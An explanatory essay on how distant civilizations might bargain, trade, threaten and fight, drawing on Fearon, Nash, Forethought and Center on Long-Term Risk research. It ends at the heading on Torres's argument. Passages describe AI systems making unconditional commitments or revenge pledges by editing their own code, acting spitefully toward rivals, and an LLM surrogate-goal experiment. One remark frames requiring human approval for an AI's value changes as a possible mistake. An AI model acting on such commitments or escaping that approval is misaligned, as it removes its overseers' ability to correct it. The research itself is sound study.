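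Little binding law restricts messages to other civilizations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their citizens' activities in space but does not mention messages to aliens. National regulators license powerful transmitters mainly to prevent interference with other users. *The Search for Technosignatures* confirms that, as of May 2026, no policy limited such messages. Gertz has proposed national laws and an international treaty to regulate them. Such laws might be easier to enforce than they sound, because only a few observatories and companies own antennas that can send a strong signal to another star, and a regulator could make prior consultation a condition of their licenses.

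## How civilizations could divide resources without war

Civilizations that can communicate may have to negotiate over territory. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division should leave both better off than fighting would. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that a good theory of war therefore has to explain why rational rivals fail to agree on such a division.

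### The shares that beat war

Suppose civilizations A and B both want a region worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. Fighting is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer peace if A's share x satisfies

p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If civilization A would win a war against civilization B over a region with probability 0.6, and each side would lose a tenth of the region's value by fighting, then war is worth 0.5 of that value to A and 0.3 to B. Both do better with any peaceful division that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range.

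More destructive wars widen the range of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If war destroys a fraction d of the region and the winner takes the rest, the range has width d. If only a fifth of the region's value would survive and A has a 60 percent chance of winning, both sides would do better with any share for A between 0.12 and 0.92. The ruinous wars between galaxies that Millidge describes should therefore leave the widest range of acceptable treaties, although a wider range also gives negotiators more to disagree about.

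The model assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that both dislike the costs of war. A spiteful civilization would count some of its rival's losses as gains, which narrows the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. If striking first gives a large advantage, there may be no division that both sides would stick to, even though many would be better for both than war.

### What each side hides

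Rivals can fail to reach a deal that would benefit both because each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose A would win a war for a region with probability 0.6 but doesn't know whether B's losses from fighting would equal 0.1 or 0.3 of the region's value. If A demands 0.7 of the region, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if its losses would be 0.3. Otherwise they fight, and A gets 0.5 on average after its own losses. If A thinks the higher losses are 60% likely, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.74 on average, compared with 0.7 for the smaller demand. A will therefore demand 0.9 and accept a 40% risk of war.

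B cannot solve this by telling A its costs. If war would cost B 0.3, B has an incentive to claim that it would cost only 0.1, so A has no reason to believe the claim. Fearon proves that in a game of this kind, such claims change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random. The same problem arises in trade. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a classic proof that a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation private cannot be sure of making every trade that would benefit both.

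Some kinds of strength would be hard to hide between stars. A civilization that captures the light of its galaxies reveals roughly how many it holds, and if both sides are near the limits of technology, neither has to guess much about the other's inventions. But the defender Millidge describes relies on dormant factories and weapons in obscure orbits, and revealing them in negotiations would show the rival where to aim. Every estimate of a distant rival's strength is also out of date because light takes time to arrive.

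On Earth, fighting eventually corrects such mistakes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that hidden information explains long wars poorly, because a few years of combat usually show each side how strong the other is. Between galaxies, an attacker would wait millions of years to see what its first shots had hit, so a war that began from overconfidence could last that long before either side discovered its mistake.

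AI systems might be able to prove what they know without revealing all of it. Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests one method in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Each side copies itself, the copies inspect each other, and they send back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study systems that reveal private information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. For example, a civilization could reveal its chance of winning a war on condition that its rival does not exploit any military secrets it learns in the process. Clifton reports that systems able to make such conditional disclosures and commitments always have an equilibrium that avoids wasteful conflict.

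This method suits long distances because the copies could meet at the frontier and bargain without waiting for messages from home. Each side would still have to check that the other had sent a true copy and not an envoy built to deceive. Clifton also warns that a complex civilization's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that a rival could learn it only from simulations that take a lot of computing power.

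### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes are hard to split, such as the giant black hole at the center of a galaxy, or a law that has to apply to everyone in a region. Fearon accepts that such prizes could cause war in principle but doubts that they often do. Rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Territory should be easy to divide among expanding civilizations, since each may hold at least 100,000 galaxies.

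Powell shows that both sides can do better than war even if the prize is truly indivisible. In the first example, the two sides could draw lots and give A a 60% chance of winning the whole region. The draw is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, and fighting is still worth 0.5 to it. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is commitment, because nobody can make the loser accept the result.

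### When power is about to shift

The inability to commit is most dangerous when one side is growing stronger. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning all the resources in a war today, but B's growth will soon reduce that to 10%. Suppose also that each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the resources by fighting. After the shift, B would rather fight than let A have more than 20%. B can promise A a permanently larger share, but nothing will make B keep the promise. A can therefore expect the equivalent of 50% if it fights now and at most 20% if it waits, so it may attack even though neither side has hidden anything and both dislike war.

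B could try to keep the peace until the shift by giving A the whole region until then. Let w be the fraction of the region's lifetime value that falls before the shift. Peace is then worth at most w + 0.2(1 − w) to A, which is more than 0.5 only if w exceeds 0.375. If the shift takes a million years and the region produces the same value every year for 100 billion years, w is only 0.00001.

This motive differs from the fear that drives a Hobbesian trap. According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, and might attack even if it knew its rival would never start a war. He thinks similar reasoning made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, because they expected a stronger Russia to press its interests in the Balkans.

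Powell derives a general condition for wars of this kind. They happen when power shifts so far from one period to the next that the change is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side receives as much as it could secure by fighting. If both sides are very patient and war destroys a fraction d of the region, the declining side attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the coming rise in its rival's chance of victory. If Δ is 0.5, war is worthwhile only if it would destroy less than a third of the region. Since Δ cannot exceed 1, no shift can justify a war that destroys half the region or more. Mature civilizations that are spread across many galaxies therefore have little reason to fight preventive wars if Millidge is right about the damage. A young civilization on one planet is in much more danger, because a stronger neighbor could destroy it and leave nearly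 all the resources of its star system intact.

Light lag can make a gradual shift in power look sudden, because power can change a lot between one chance to respond and the next. Neighbors 100 light years apart need 200 years to exchange an offer and a reply, and a young industrial civilization could become far more powerful in that time. Power would shift less between negotiations among old civilizations, because they would gain it mainly by settling more territory over millions of years, and their outposts on a shared border could renegotiate much more often.

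The rising side can also prevent a war by giving up some of its future strength. In the example, B would have to give A enough galaxies or weapons to keep A's later chance of victory at 0.4 or higher, since A could then still secure 0.5. European powers once followed a similar practice, expecting a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too.

Concessions can be dangerous if they help the other side demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for further concessions. The Soviet Union then invaded. Fearon finds that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession changes the odds of victory abruptly. Ceding one galaxy out of a million would hardly change the odds, so large civilizations could adjust a border in small steps.

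War can also be tempting when power isn't shifting, because peace may require defenses that consume many resources. If A holds 0.6 of the region but must forever use a quarter of that to guard it, peace leaves A with only 0.45. A would do better to fight if it expected to get 0.5 from war and winning would let it disarm. Powell describes this motive for states, and it would also apply to the military build-up that Hanson fears along interstellar borders. An arms treaty would remove the motive if each side could check that the other was complying.

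### Choosing one division

Two sides that agree to avoid war still have to choose a share within the bargaining range. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950. Let u_A and u_B be what the two sides gain from a division, and let d_A and d_B be what they would get if bargaining failed, which is called the disagreement point. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

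Nash proved that his bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. No other available division would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The rule treats sides in identical positions alike. The outcome doesn't depend on the units in which either side measures its welfare, and removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change it.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected the last condition in 1975. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point. In the first example, both solutions give A a share of 0.6, halfway between 0.5 and 0.7.

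The disagreement point can affect the shares more than the choice of rule does. If A could fight without using up any resources, war would be worth 0.6 to it instead of 0.5, and both solutions would raise its share from 0.6 to 0.65. Civilizations that expect to bargain therefore have a reason to spend resources on weapons they never plan to use.

The effect is larger when the two sides want different things. Suppose L and S are dividing 1,000 galaxies. L values every galaxy equally. S gets 99% of what it wants from its first galaxy and the last 1% in equal parts from the other 999. The table compares two disagreement points. In the first, they would fight a war that L has a 60% chance of winning. The winner would take all the galaxies, and each side would lose a tenth of the value it places on having all 1,000. In the second, defenses are so strong that each side would hold 400 galaxies and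 200 would go to waste.

| If bargaining fails | Galaxies for S, Nash solution | Galaxies for S, Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
| War for everything | 1 | About 4 |
| Each side holds 400 | 500 | 500 |

When S faces a 60% chance of losing everything, one safe galaxy is a very good outcome for it, so L can keep nearly all the rest. When S already holds 400 galaxies, its first galaxy is safe either way. Only the last 1% of what it wants is at stake, and for that 1%, S values each additional galaxy equally, just as L does. Strong defenses therefore protect modest civilizations from having to settle for very little.

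Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that people who bargained today might be satisfied with a small share of the future, because their most urgent wants take few resources to meet. Once they were rich, they would be harder to satisfy, because more resources would be the main thing left for them to want.

### What they could trade

In the second case, S ends up with 499 galaxies that it barely wants. It could trade most of them to L for something it values more. Since matter is hard to ship, Sandberg expects L to offer information or a service in return. A civilization might trade its scientific records, or run a computation for a distant civilization and send back the answer. Sandberg adds that these deals would spread at the speed of light and could cross political borders.

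Mature civilizations may have few inventions left to teach each other, but they could still trade promises not to do certain things, such as settle a region or create minds that suffer. These promises require no shipping and can be very valuable to a civilization that cares about what happens far away.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a moral trade as an exchange in which moral concerns motivate one or both sides. Suppose most people want a future that seems good by ordinary standards, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy within reach. Each group would get almost everything it hoped for, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the minority gives up only one galaxy.

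Trades like this depend on the two sides valuing different things. One civilization might prefer nearby resources while another doesn't mind where they are. One might want resources soon while the other is willing to wait. A civilization that tolerates risk could trade a safe claim closer to home for a claim to a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

Two civilizations have much less to gain from compromise if both value resources linearly, so that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good. Suppose each holds 500 galaxies, and each side's best use of a galaxy is worthless to the other. They could agree to use all 1,000 for a compromise that achieves 60% of the possible value by both standards. Each would then get the equivalent of 600 galaxies, a gain of 20%. A compromise below 50% would make both worse off, and even a perfect one could only double what each has. As Forethought's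 *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes, gaining a hundredfold this way would require a use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

Even parties with similar values may have no good compromise available. Forethought's example is two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. No single act of worship serves both gods, so each might gain more from a deal with an environmentalist than from a deal with the other.

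Larger groups can do better if they share a goal. Suppose ten civilizations with equal resources each value a shared good, such as happy societies anywhere, a fifth as much as their own favorite project. Acting alone, each would spend everything on its own project. If all ten funded the shared good instead, each would get ten times as much of something it values a fifth as much, so it would be twice as well off. But each would gain even more if the other nine switched while it kept funding its own project.

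On Earth, governments use taxes to make people contribute to shared goods. Without a government, the civilizations could sign a contract that takes effect only if everyone joins, but a single refusal would block it. If the contract could take effect with one signature missing, each civilization could hope to be the one that benefits without contributing. Forethought adds that a civilization able to edit its own values might make itself stop caring about the shared good, so that others wouldn't ask it to contribute.

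Moral trade also requires each side to reveal what it cares about, which could help a hostile neighbor to extort it.

### Making an agreement last

Civilizations have no court above them to enforce a treaty, but they might build enforcement into their own machines. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, describes AI-enforced treaties that would bind every military and police system on both sides. If each side could verify this, neither would have an army that would break the treaty.

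Distance makes this much harder than it would be on Earth. Inspectors at the border could examine the nearest weapons, but a fleet built hundreds of millions of light years behind it could stay hidden for a very long time. The treaty would also have to reach settlers who had already left. A message sent 1,000 years after a ship departs at 99% of light speed would take another 99,000 years to catch up. Settlers would therefore have to leave already willing to keep future treaties, and the same is true of any other policy toward neighbors.

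Clifton describes a more complete solution, in which the two sides build a successor AI whose goal is to carry out the treaty, then hand their resources over to it. This could also avert a preventive war. In the example of shifting power, the successor could permanently give A's goals a weight of 0.6 and B's goals 0.4. Both would do better than in an immediate war, and B could no longer use its later strength to demand more. The handover is the dangerous step, because a side that secretly kept some weapons could seize what the other had surrendered. Handing over a few galaxies at a time would limit how much either side could lose if the other cheated.

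The ability to make firm commitments can also lead to war. Suppose A commits to accept no less than 0.65 of the region and B commits to accept no less than 0.45. Either demand would have been reasonable alone, but together they add up to 1.10, so the two sides fight. If A and B are a million light years apart and commit less than a million years apart, neither can have known of the other's commitment when it made its own. Under relativity, there is no fact about which came first. Clifton suggests that each side could add a fallback in advance, such as a promise to try a second bargaining procedure if their first demands conflict.

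If two civilizations agree to leave a buffer zone empty, some breaches become easy to see because any settlement there is a violation. The zone also gives each side more warning of approaching fleets, though not of lasers. A territory 370 million light years wide would give up less than 1% of its volume by leaving a strip half a million light years deep unused along every border. The main weakness is that a third party may settle the zone.

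A third civilization could guarantee a treaty by promising to side with the victim of any breach. The two parties might also let it hold some of their border galaxies as a deposit that either would lose by cheating. A guarantee works best where the three territories meet, since a more distant guarantor would take longer to learn of a breach and respond. The guarantor would also need a reason to keep its promise, since it might prefer to take a bribe or let its neighbors exhaust each other.

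Light-speed delay makes promises about conduct harder to enforce than borders. Outposts on either side of a border can detect an intrusion and respond within years. But if a civilization promises not to create suffering minds and then does so 300 million light years inside its territory, its neighbor won't find out for 300 million years, and any punishment will take at least another 300 million to arrive. To enforce such a promise, the neighbor would need trusted inspectors or treaty-bound AI systems throughout the territory. The moral trades with the largest benefits may therefore be among the hardest to enforce.

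### Cooperation without contact

Some philosophers think that civilizations could cooperate even if they are too far apart ever to exchange a signal. The idea starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives the example of two AI agents that run the same code. Neither can influence the other, but each agent's decision is strong evidence of what the other will decide. On some theories of rational choice, each should therefore cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

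Caspar Oesterheld applied the idea to distant civilizations in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many civilizations that reason much as we do. Taking their values into account gives us better evidence that they take ours into account. Oesterheld argues that all the participants should pursue the same goal, a weighted sum of what each of them values, to gain the most from this.

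No one could enforce such an arrangement, but a civilization that kept everything for itself couldn't count on similar civilizations to share. According to Forethought, its decision would give it evidence that others whose decisions resemble its own are also keeping everything.

Anyone who judges choices only by their effects will reject the argument, since nothing we do can affect these civilizations. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) objects that even if we accept this kind of evidence, our decisions may be much stronger evidence about civilizations that share our values than about those that don't.

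Suppose a civilization can create three units of what a stranger values by giving up one unit of what it values itself, and that as many distant civilizations share our values as hold the strangers' values. Our cooperating is evidence that the strangers are helping us, but also that civilizations with our values are giving up resources we would want them to keep. We gain overall only if our choice is more than a third as informative about the strangers as it is about those who share our values. If DiGiovanni is right about how decisions are correlated, our choice may well be less informative than that, and keeping the resources would then be the best evidence of a good outcome by our values.

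## Threats and extortion as a source of suffering

A civilization that cares about distant events can gain from trade, but a hostile neighbor can exploit the same concern. Civilization A threatens civilization B by committing to do something B hates unless B concedes. Doing it would leave A somewhat worse off, and A would have no interest in it apart from the threat.

In extortion, civilization A commits to harming civilization B unless B gives up something that belongs to it. Other proposals and demands can sound similar. An offer leaves B better off than if A had never made contact, for instance if A runs a computation for B in return for a galaxy. A warning tells B about something A would do anyway, such as dimming a star that B's habitats use. Deterrence also relies on a commitment to do harm, but A asks only that B leave A's possessions alone, so a peaceful B loses nothing.

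These distinctions depend on who owns what. If both civilizations claim an empty galaxy, A may regard "stay out or we will fire" as deterrence while B regards it as extortion. Trade can also be hard to tell from extortion, as Baumann (2017) points out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Suppose B pays A to shut down an industry whose workers suffer. This is a moral trade if A built the industry for its own use, but extortion if A built it to collect the payment. B may be unable to tell which, and each payment gives other neighbors a reason to build something similar.

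### When threatening pays

Suppose civilization A demands territory from civilization B that each values at 10, and threatens B with a loss of 100 if it refuses. A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B concedes | 10 | −10 |
| B refuses and A backs down | 0 | 0 |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | −1 | −100 |

If A is free to back down, it will, because carrying out the threat would lower its payoff by 1. B can predict this and refuse. But if A has bound itself to follow through and B knows it, B does better by conceding. A then gets the territory without harming anyone.

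In practice A doesn't know whether B will concede. If the chance is q, threatening is worth 10q − (1 − q) to A, which is positive when q exceeds one in eleven. More generally, a threat pays when

q > k/(g + k)

where g is what A would gain from a concession and k is the cost of carrying out the threat. A cheap threat can therefore pay even if it usually fails. If nine targets in ten refuse, A still gains 0.1 on average from each threat, while the average target loses 91.

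### Why threateners follow through

The simplest reason a threat gets carried out is that the civilization making it misjudged its target's resolve. Civilization A threatens civilization B because B will probably concede, but B refuses.

Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage threats and increase the total harm. In the example, suppose A always follows through but only 5% of targets believe it and concede. A would then lose 0.45 on average by threatening, so it makes no threats. If better proof of A's commitment raises the share that concedes to 50%, A gains on average by threatening, and it carries out half of its threats. The harm disappears again only if nearly everyone concedes.

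Reputation can give both sides a reason to stand firm. If conceding would bring B ten more demands of the same size, B would lose 110 by conceding and only 100 by refusing once. If A plans to threaten ten other civilizations, and carrying out its threat against B would make each of them two percentage points more likely to concede, A would lose 1 by carrying it out and gain an expected 2.2. News of A's conduct travels no faster than light, so this motive is strongest where other potential targets are nearby.

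Both sides may also have made incompatible commitments before they met. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat themselves. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

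A side wins such a race if the other side learns of its commitment before making its own, but light lag can keep each side from knowing what the other has committed to. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One treats any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war. In the earlier example of L and S, who would otherwise fight over 1,000 galaxies, the two solutions differ by about three galaxies.

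Each side could promise to withdraw its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni notes in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that each might keep its commitment unconditional because it expects its rival to exploit such a promise by demanding more.

Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents might not foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough. Thinking longer gives a rival time to commit first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that superintelligent AI could avoid this pressure by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Days later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and made only the weaker claim that the method might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating to disaster.

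Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo doubts that this would hold for AI. People can seldom commit to lifelong revenge at will, whereas an AI might do so by editing its own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that such a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand decisions over to AI.

### Why altruism creates exposure

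Strong borders and scattered habitats protect a selfish civilization from threats as well as attacks, because it has to fear only harm that reaches it. If a civilization cares about suffering anywhere, a neighbor could threaten to create suffering minds inside the neighbor's own territory, where the first civilization's defenses are useless. The neighbor could be much weaker, and if it is indifferent to suffering, the threat might use few of its resources.

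In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals to extort resources from Bob. Whatever Bob chooses, the world will probably be worse by his standards than if Alice had never existed. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that those with the best values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

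Light lag weakens threats of harm deep inside A's territory, just as it makes promises about conduct there hard to enforce. B might have to wait hundreds of millions of years to see whether A had caused the harm, or had stopped after B gave in. Even then, B might be unable to detect suffering inside a computer. If B can never check, A gains no reputation by following through, so B has more reason to suspect a bluff. With the payoffs above, B should refuse if it thinks A is less than 10% likely to carry out the threat, provided that refusing has no other effects.

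This protection is incomplete. B could check a threat near a shared border much more easily. A civilization that simply multiplies harm by probability might also concede to a very unlikely threat if the claimed harm were large enough, unless it had some reason to become more skeptical as the claims grow. And if B dismisses a threat as a bluff when A has already built machines to carry it out automatically, those machines may make the minds suffer even if nobody can see the result.

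### How much value executed threats could destroy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the expected value of a future in which groups with different values bargain with each other. Suppose a fraction s of all resources goes into carrying out threats and the rest into good things. If a unit of resources spent on harm does w times as much bad as a unit spent well does good, the total value is

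(1 − s) − ws

and reaches zero when s = 1/(1 + w).

| Weight of bads relative to goods (w) | Share that cancels all value | Total value if the share is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.0% | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −9.01 |

Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons why w might be large. Some moral views give more weight to suffering than to happiness. Some bad things may also take fewer resources to create than any good that would make up for them. On other views, goods and bads count separately, and the total good has a limit while the total bad has none or a much higher one. A vast future could then reach the limit on the good while the bad kept growing. But they think a future close to the best possible would remain likely if value has an upper limit, goods and bads count together, and bads have no extra weight.

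Their conclusion depends on how common executed threats would be, which they don't estimate. The game above suggests a rough limit on the resources spent on harm. A threatener that judges the odds correctly expects to gain more from concessions than it spends on carrying out threats, so over many threats, the resources spent on harm should be less than the resources extorted. But if w is 100, extorting 1% of all resources could still support enough harm to cancel nearly everything good. The limit also doesn't hold for threateners that are overconfident or enjoy doing harm.

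MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that threats might be quite hard to prevent, and that if nobody prevents them, the future could easily be worse than nothing. But he and Moorhouse say they have not looked closely at the subject. They also say that very little has been published on it, partly because researchers hesitate to spread their work when learning about threats can make them more likely. Outsiders therefore can't check whether unpublished research makes the danger look larger or smaller.

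### Suffering as a by-product of war

War could also cause suffering that nobody threatened or intended. A war between galaxies might last millions of years and use vast numbers of digital minds as soldiers, pilots and repair crews. Nobody knows whether minds built for such work would feel pain. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, suggests that useful learning algorithms might resemble the pain processes in human brains closely enough to suffer, and that civilizations competing for power would use them anyway. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would need many intelligent and possibly sentient robots to run its mines and factories.

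Tomasik also worries that rival AI systems planning for war might simulate many possible battles, in fine detail for accuracy. If each side simulated a battle a million times, with combatants detailed enough to feel pain, nearly all the suffering would take place in the simulations. That suffering would occur even if the preparations deterred the war. A civilization could avoid this by using simpler models of its soldiers, at some loss of accuracy.

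Captives could suffer for much longer than human prisoners do, because a captor could copy a digital mind and keep the copies running indefinitely. Defenders could encrypt minds at risk of capture, and both sides could sign a treaty on the treatment of prisoners, but the treaty would be hard to enforce deep inside a captor's territory.

Some civilizations might want their enemies to suffer. Clifton considers pure spite unlikely but notes that competition can favor milder forms of it. If an AI's training rewards it for doing better than its rivals, it can gain by harming them even if it also loses something. The same could be true of settlers who compete for a frontier. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival indefinitely than accept an agreement they dislike. Two such agents that wanted different agreements could fight forever, even if neither had made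 a commitment.

### Refusing to give in

If everyone knew that B never conceded, threatening B would only waste resources. But a threatener may have committed itself before learning of this policy, or may not believe it. The policy also gives little protection if threateners can't tell B apart from other targets. In the example, threatening unknown targets benefits the threatener unless fewer than one in eleven would give in. Civilizations that refuse would therefore suffer because others are expected to concede.

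Baumann raises the further difficulty that a policy of refusing to give in to threats makes threateners worse off, so they have a reason to punish civilizations that adopt it, to discourage others from doing the same.

A less rigid policy is to give in some of the time. Clifton mentions such a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents that disagree about fairness. Suppose A thinks an even split is fair and B demands 60%. If A accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or 83%, B expects slightly less than the 50% it would get by demanding an even split. B therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, and if B sincerely believes that 60% is fair, they still reach a deal about five times in six.

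By the same reasoning, B could concede to the threat in the table just under one time in eleven without making the threat profitable. If A makes the threat anyway, B still suffers the full harm more than 90% of the time. B also has to estimate what A stands to gain and lose, and will encourage threats if it gets these estimates wrong.

The two sides could instead adopt a bargaining rule that ignores threats. The disagreement point would then be what each side would have if they left each other alone, so neither would get a larger share by being able to cause harm. But a civilization that profits from threats has little reason to accept the rule, and neighbors who claim the same galaxy may disagree about what leaving each other alone means. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented harmful threats, or that such a system would be stable.

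### Surrogate goals

In 2016 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a way to make executed threats harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Baumann then published the first account of it and coined the term "surrogate goal". Clifton's research agenda for the center, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), also discusses the idea.

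A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that threats target it instead of what the agent originally cared about. In Baumann's example, Alice makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she gives in as often as before and the new threat takes no more resources, the extortionist loses nothing by switching. If she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless sphere. In the game above, the harm to B's original values would fall from 100 to zero while A's payoffs stayed the same.

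B would still lose territory whenever it conceded. The method also works only if A believes B has really changed. Once B has adopted the surrogate goal, it has a reason to hide the change, because revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. Between distant civilizations, the announcement would take millions of years to arrive, and until then A would continue to threaten B's original values. B would be no worse off, because it would still care about those values and respond as it always had.

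Making the surrogate threat exactly as attractive as the original is also difficult. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers cases where the target doesn't know how much a threatener would lose by carrying out a threat, because the loss depends on things like reputation and the reactions of third parties. Suppose some threateners would lose 1 by carrying out the original threat and others would lose 3, while all of them would lose 2 by carrying out the surrogate threat. The first group would stick to the original threat, while the second would switch and find the target more attractive to threaten than before.

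Altruistic civilizations face an additional problem with surrogate goals, because a threat to create suffering puts pressure on every civilization that cares about suffering. If ten such civilizations adopt ten different surrogate goals, a threat against any one of those goals affects only one of them, so a threatener may still prefer to threaten suffering. Baumann describes the same problem for a family whose members all want Alice to survive. A shared surrogate goal would help, but civilizations that can't easily communicate would have trouble choosing the same one.

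Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tested whether a model responded to both the same way. Simply instructing the model worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, as did a three-step method in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and responds to the translation in a fresh session that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method had the fewest side effects in other situations.

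The experiment shows that designers can build a target that treats two threats alike. It doesn't test whether a threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat, which is the harder problem between civilizations.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how two sides bargain that leaves both at least as well off as before, however they would have bargained without it. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair or predict who would have backed down.

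*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Before they play, the two sides agree to announce symbolic moves and let those moves determine what they actually do.

| Moves | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
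| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the same choices are still better, and both sides should play as they would have without the agreement. The agreement improves the payoffs by using a move that B would never choose on its own, a full concession worth 8 to A and nothing to B. If A dares and B swerves, B makes this concession and A pays B 3. If both dare, a lottery decides the outcome, with only a 5 in 12 chance of the real crash.

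DiGiovanni's agenda describes two versions that could apply to war. In one, the sides make their usual demands but, if bargaining fails, accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They would have to agree on the size and kind of each side's forces, which both may want to hide, and ensure that the simulated soldiers aren't sentient. The other version is renegotiation. Suppose A demands 50% of a region, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands but agree in advance to fight without the device if talks fail.

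Many such agreements may be possible, and the sides can disagree about which to use. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between the players made safe Pareto improvements much more common but tended to make choosing among them harder. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) offers a partial solution based on renegotiation. Under certain conditions, each side prefers to take part, and neither ends up worse off than if it had fully accepted the other's demands.

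The result assumes that the sides commit independently, which distant civilizations might do naturally because neither can see what the other is deciding. It also assumes that each side can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different ones, which interstellar distances would make harder. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that are easier to check, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon, because the other side can detect a breach afterward. Between galaxies, that detection could come millions of years after the breach.

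Making conflict less harmful may also tempt each side to demand more. DiGiovanni expects civilizations to refuse an agreement to limit the harm unless they can tell that it won't have this effect. A side might therefore have to prove what it would have demanded without the agreement, and researchers have not settled exactly what it would have to prove.

DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special effort, but that hasty early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. An expanding civilization could make the same mistake by launching settlers with fixed bargaining instructions, since later corrections might not reach them in time.

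## War among humanity's own settlements

The first foreign civilization that humanity meets may be one of its own former colonies. Radio messages between Earth and settlers around other stars would take years to arrive, and the settlers might eventually have little in common with the people who sent them. In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued in the journal *Futures* that settling space would probably lead to catastrophic wars, and that humanity should therefore delay it for as long as possible.

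### Torres's argument

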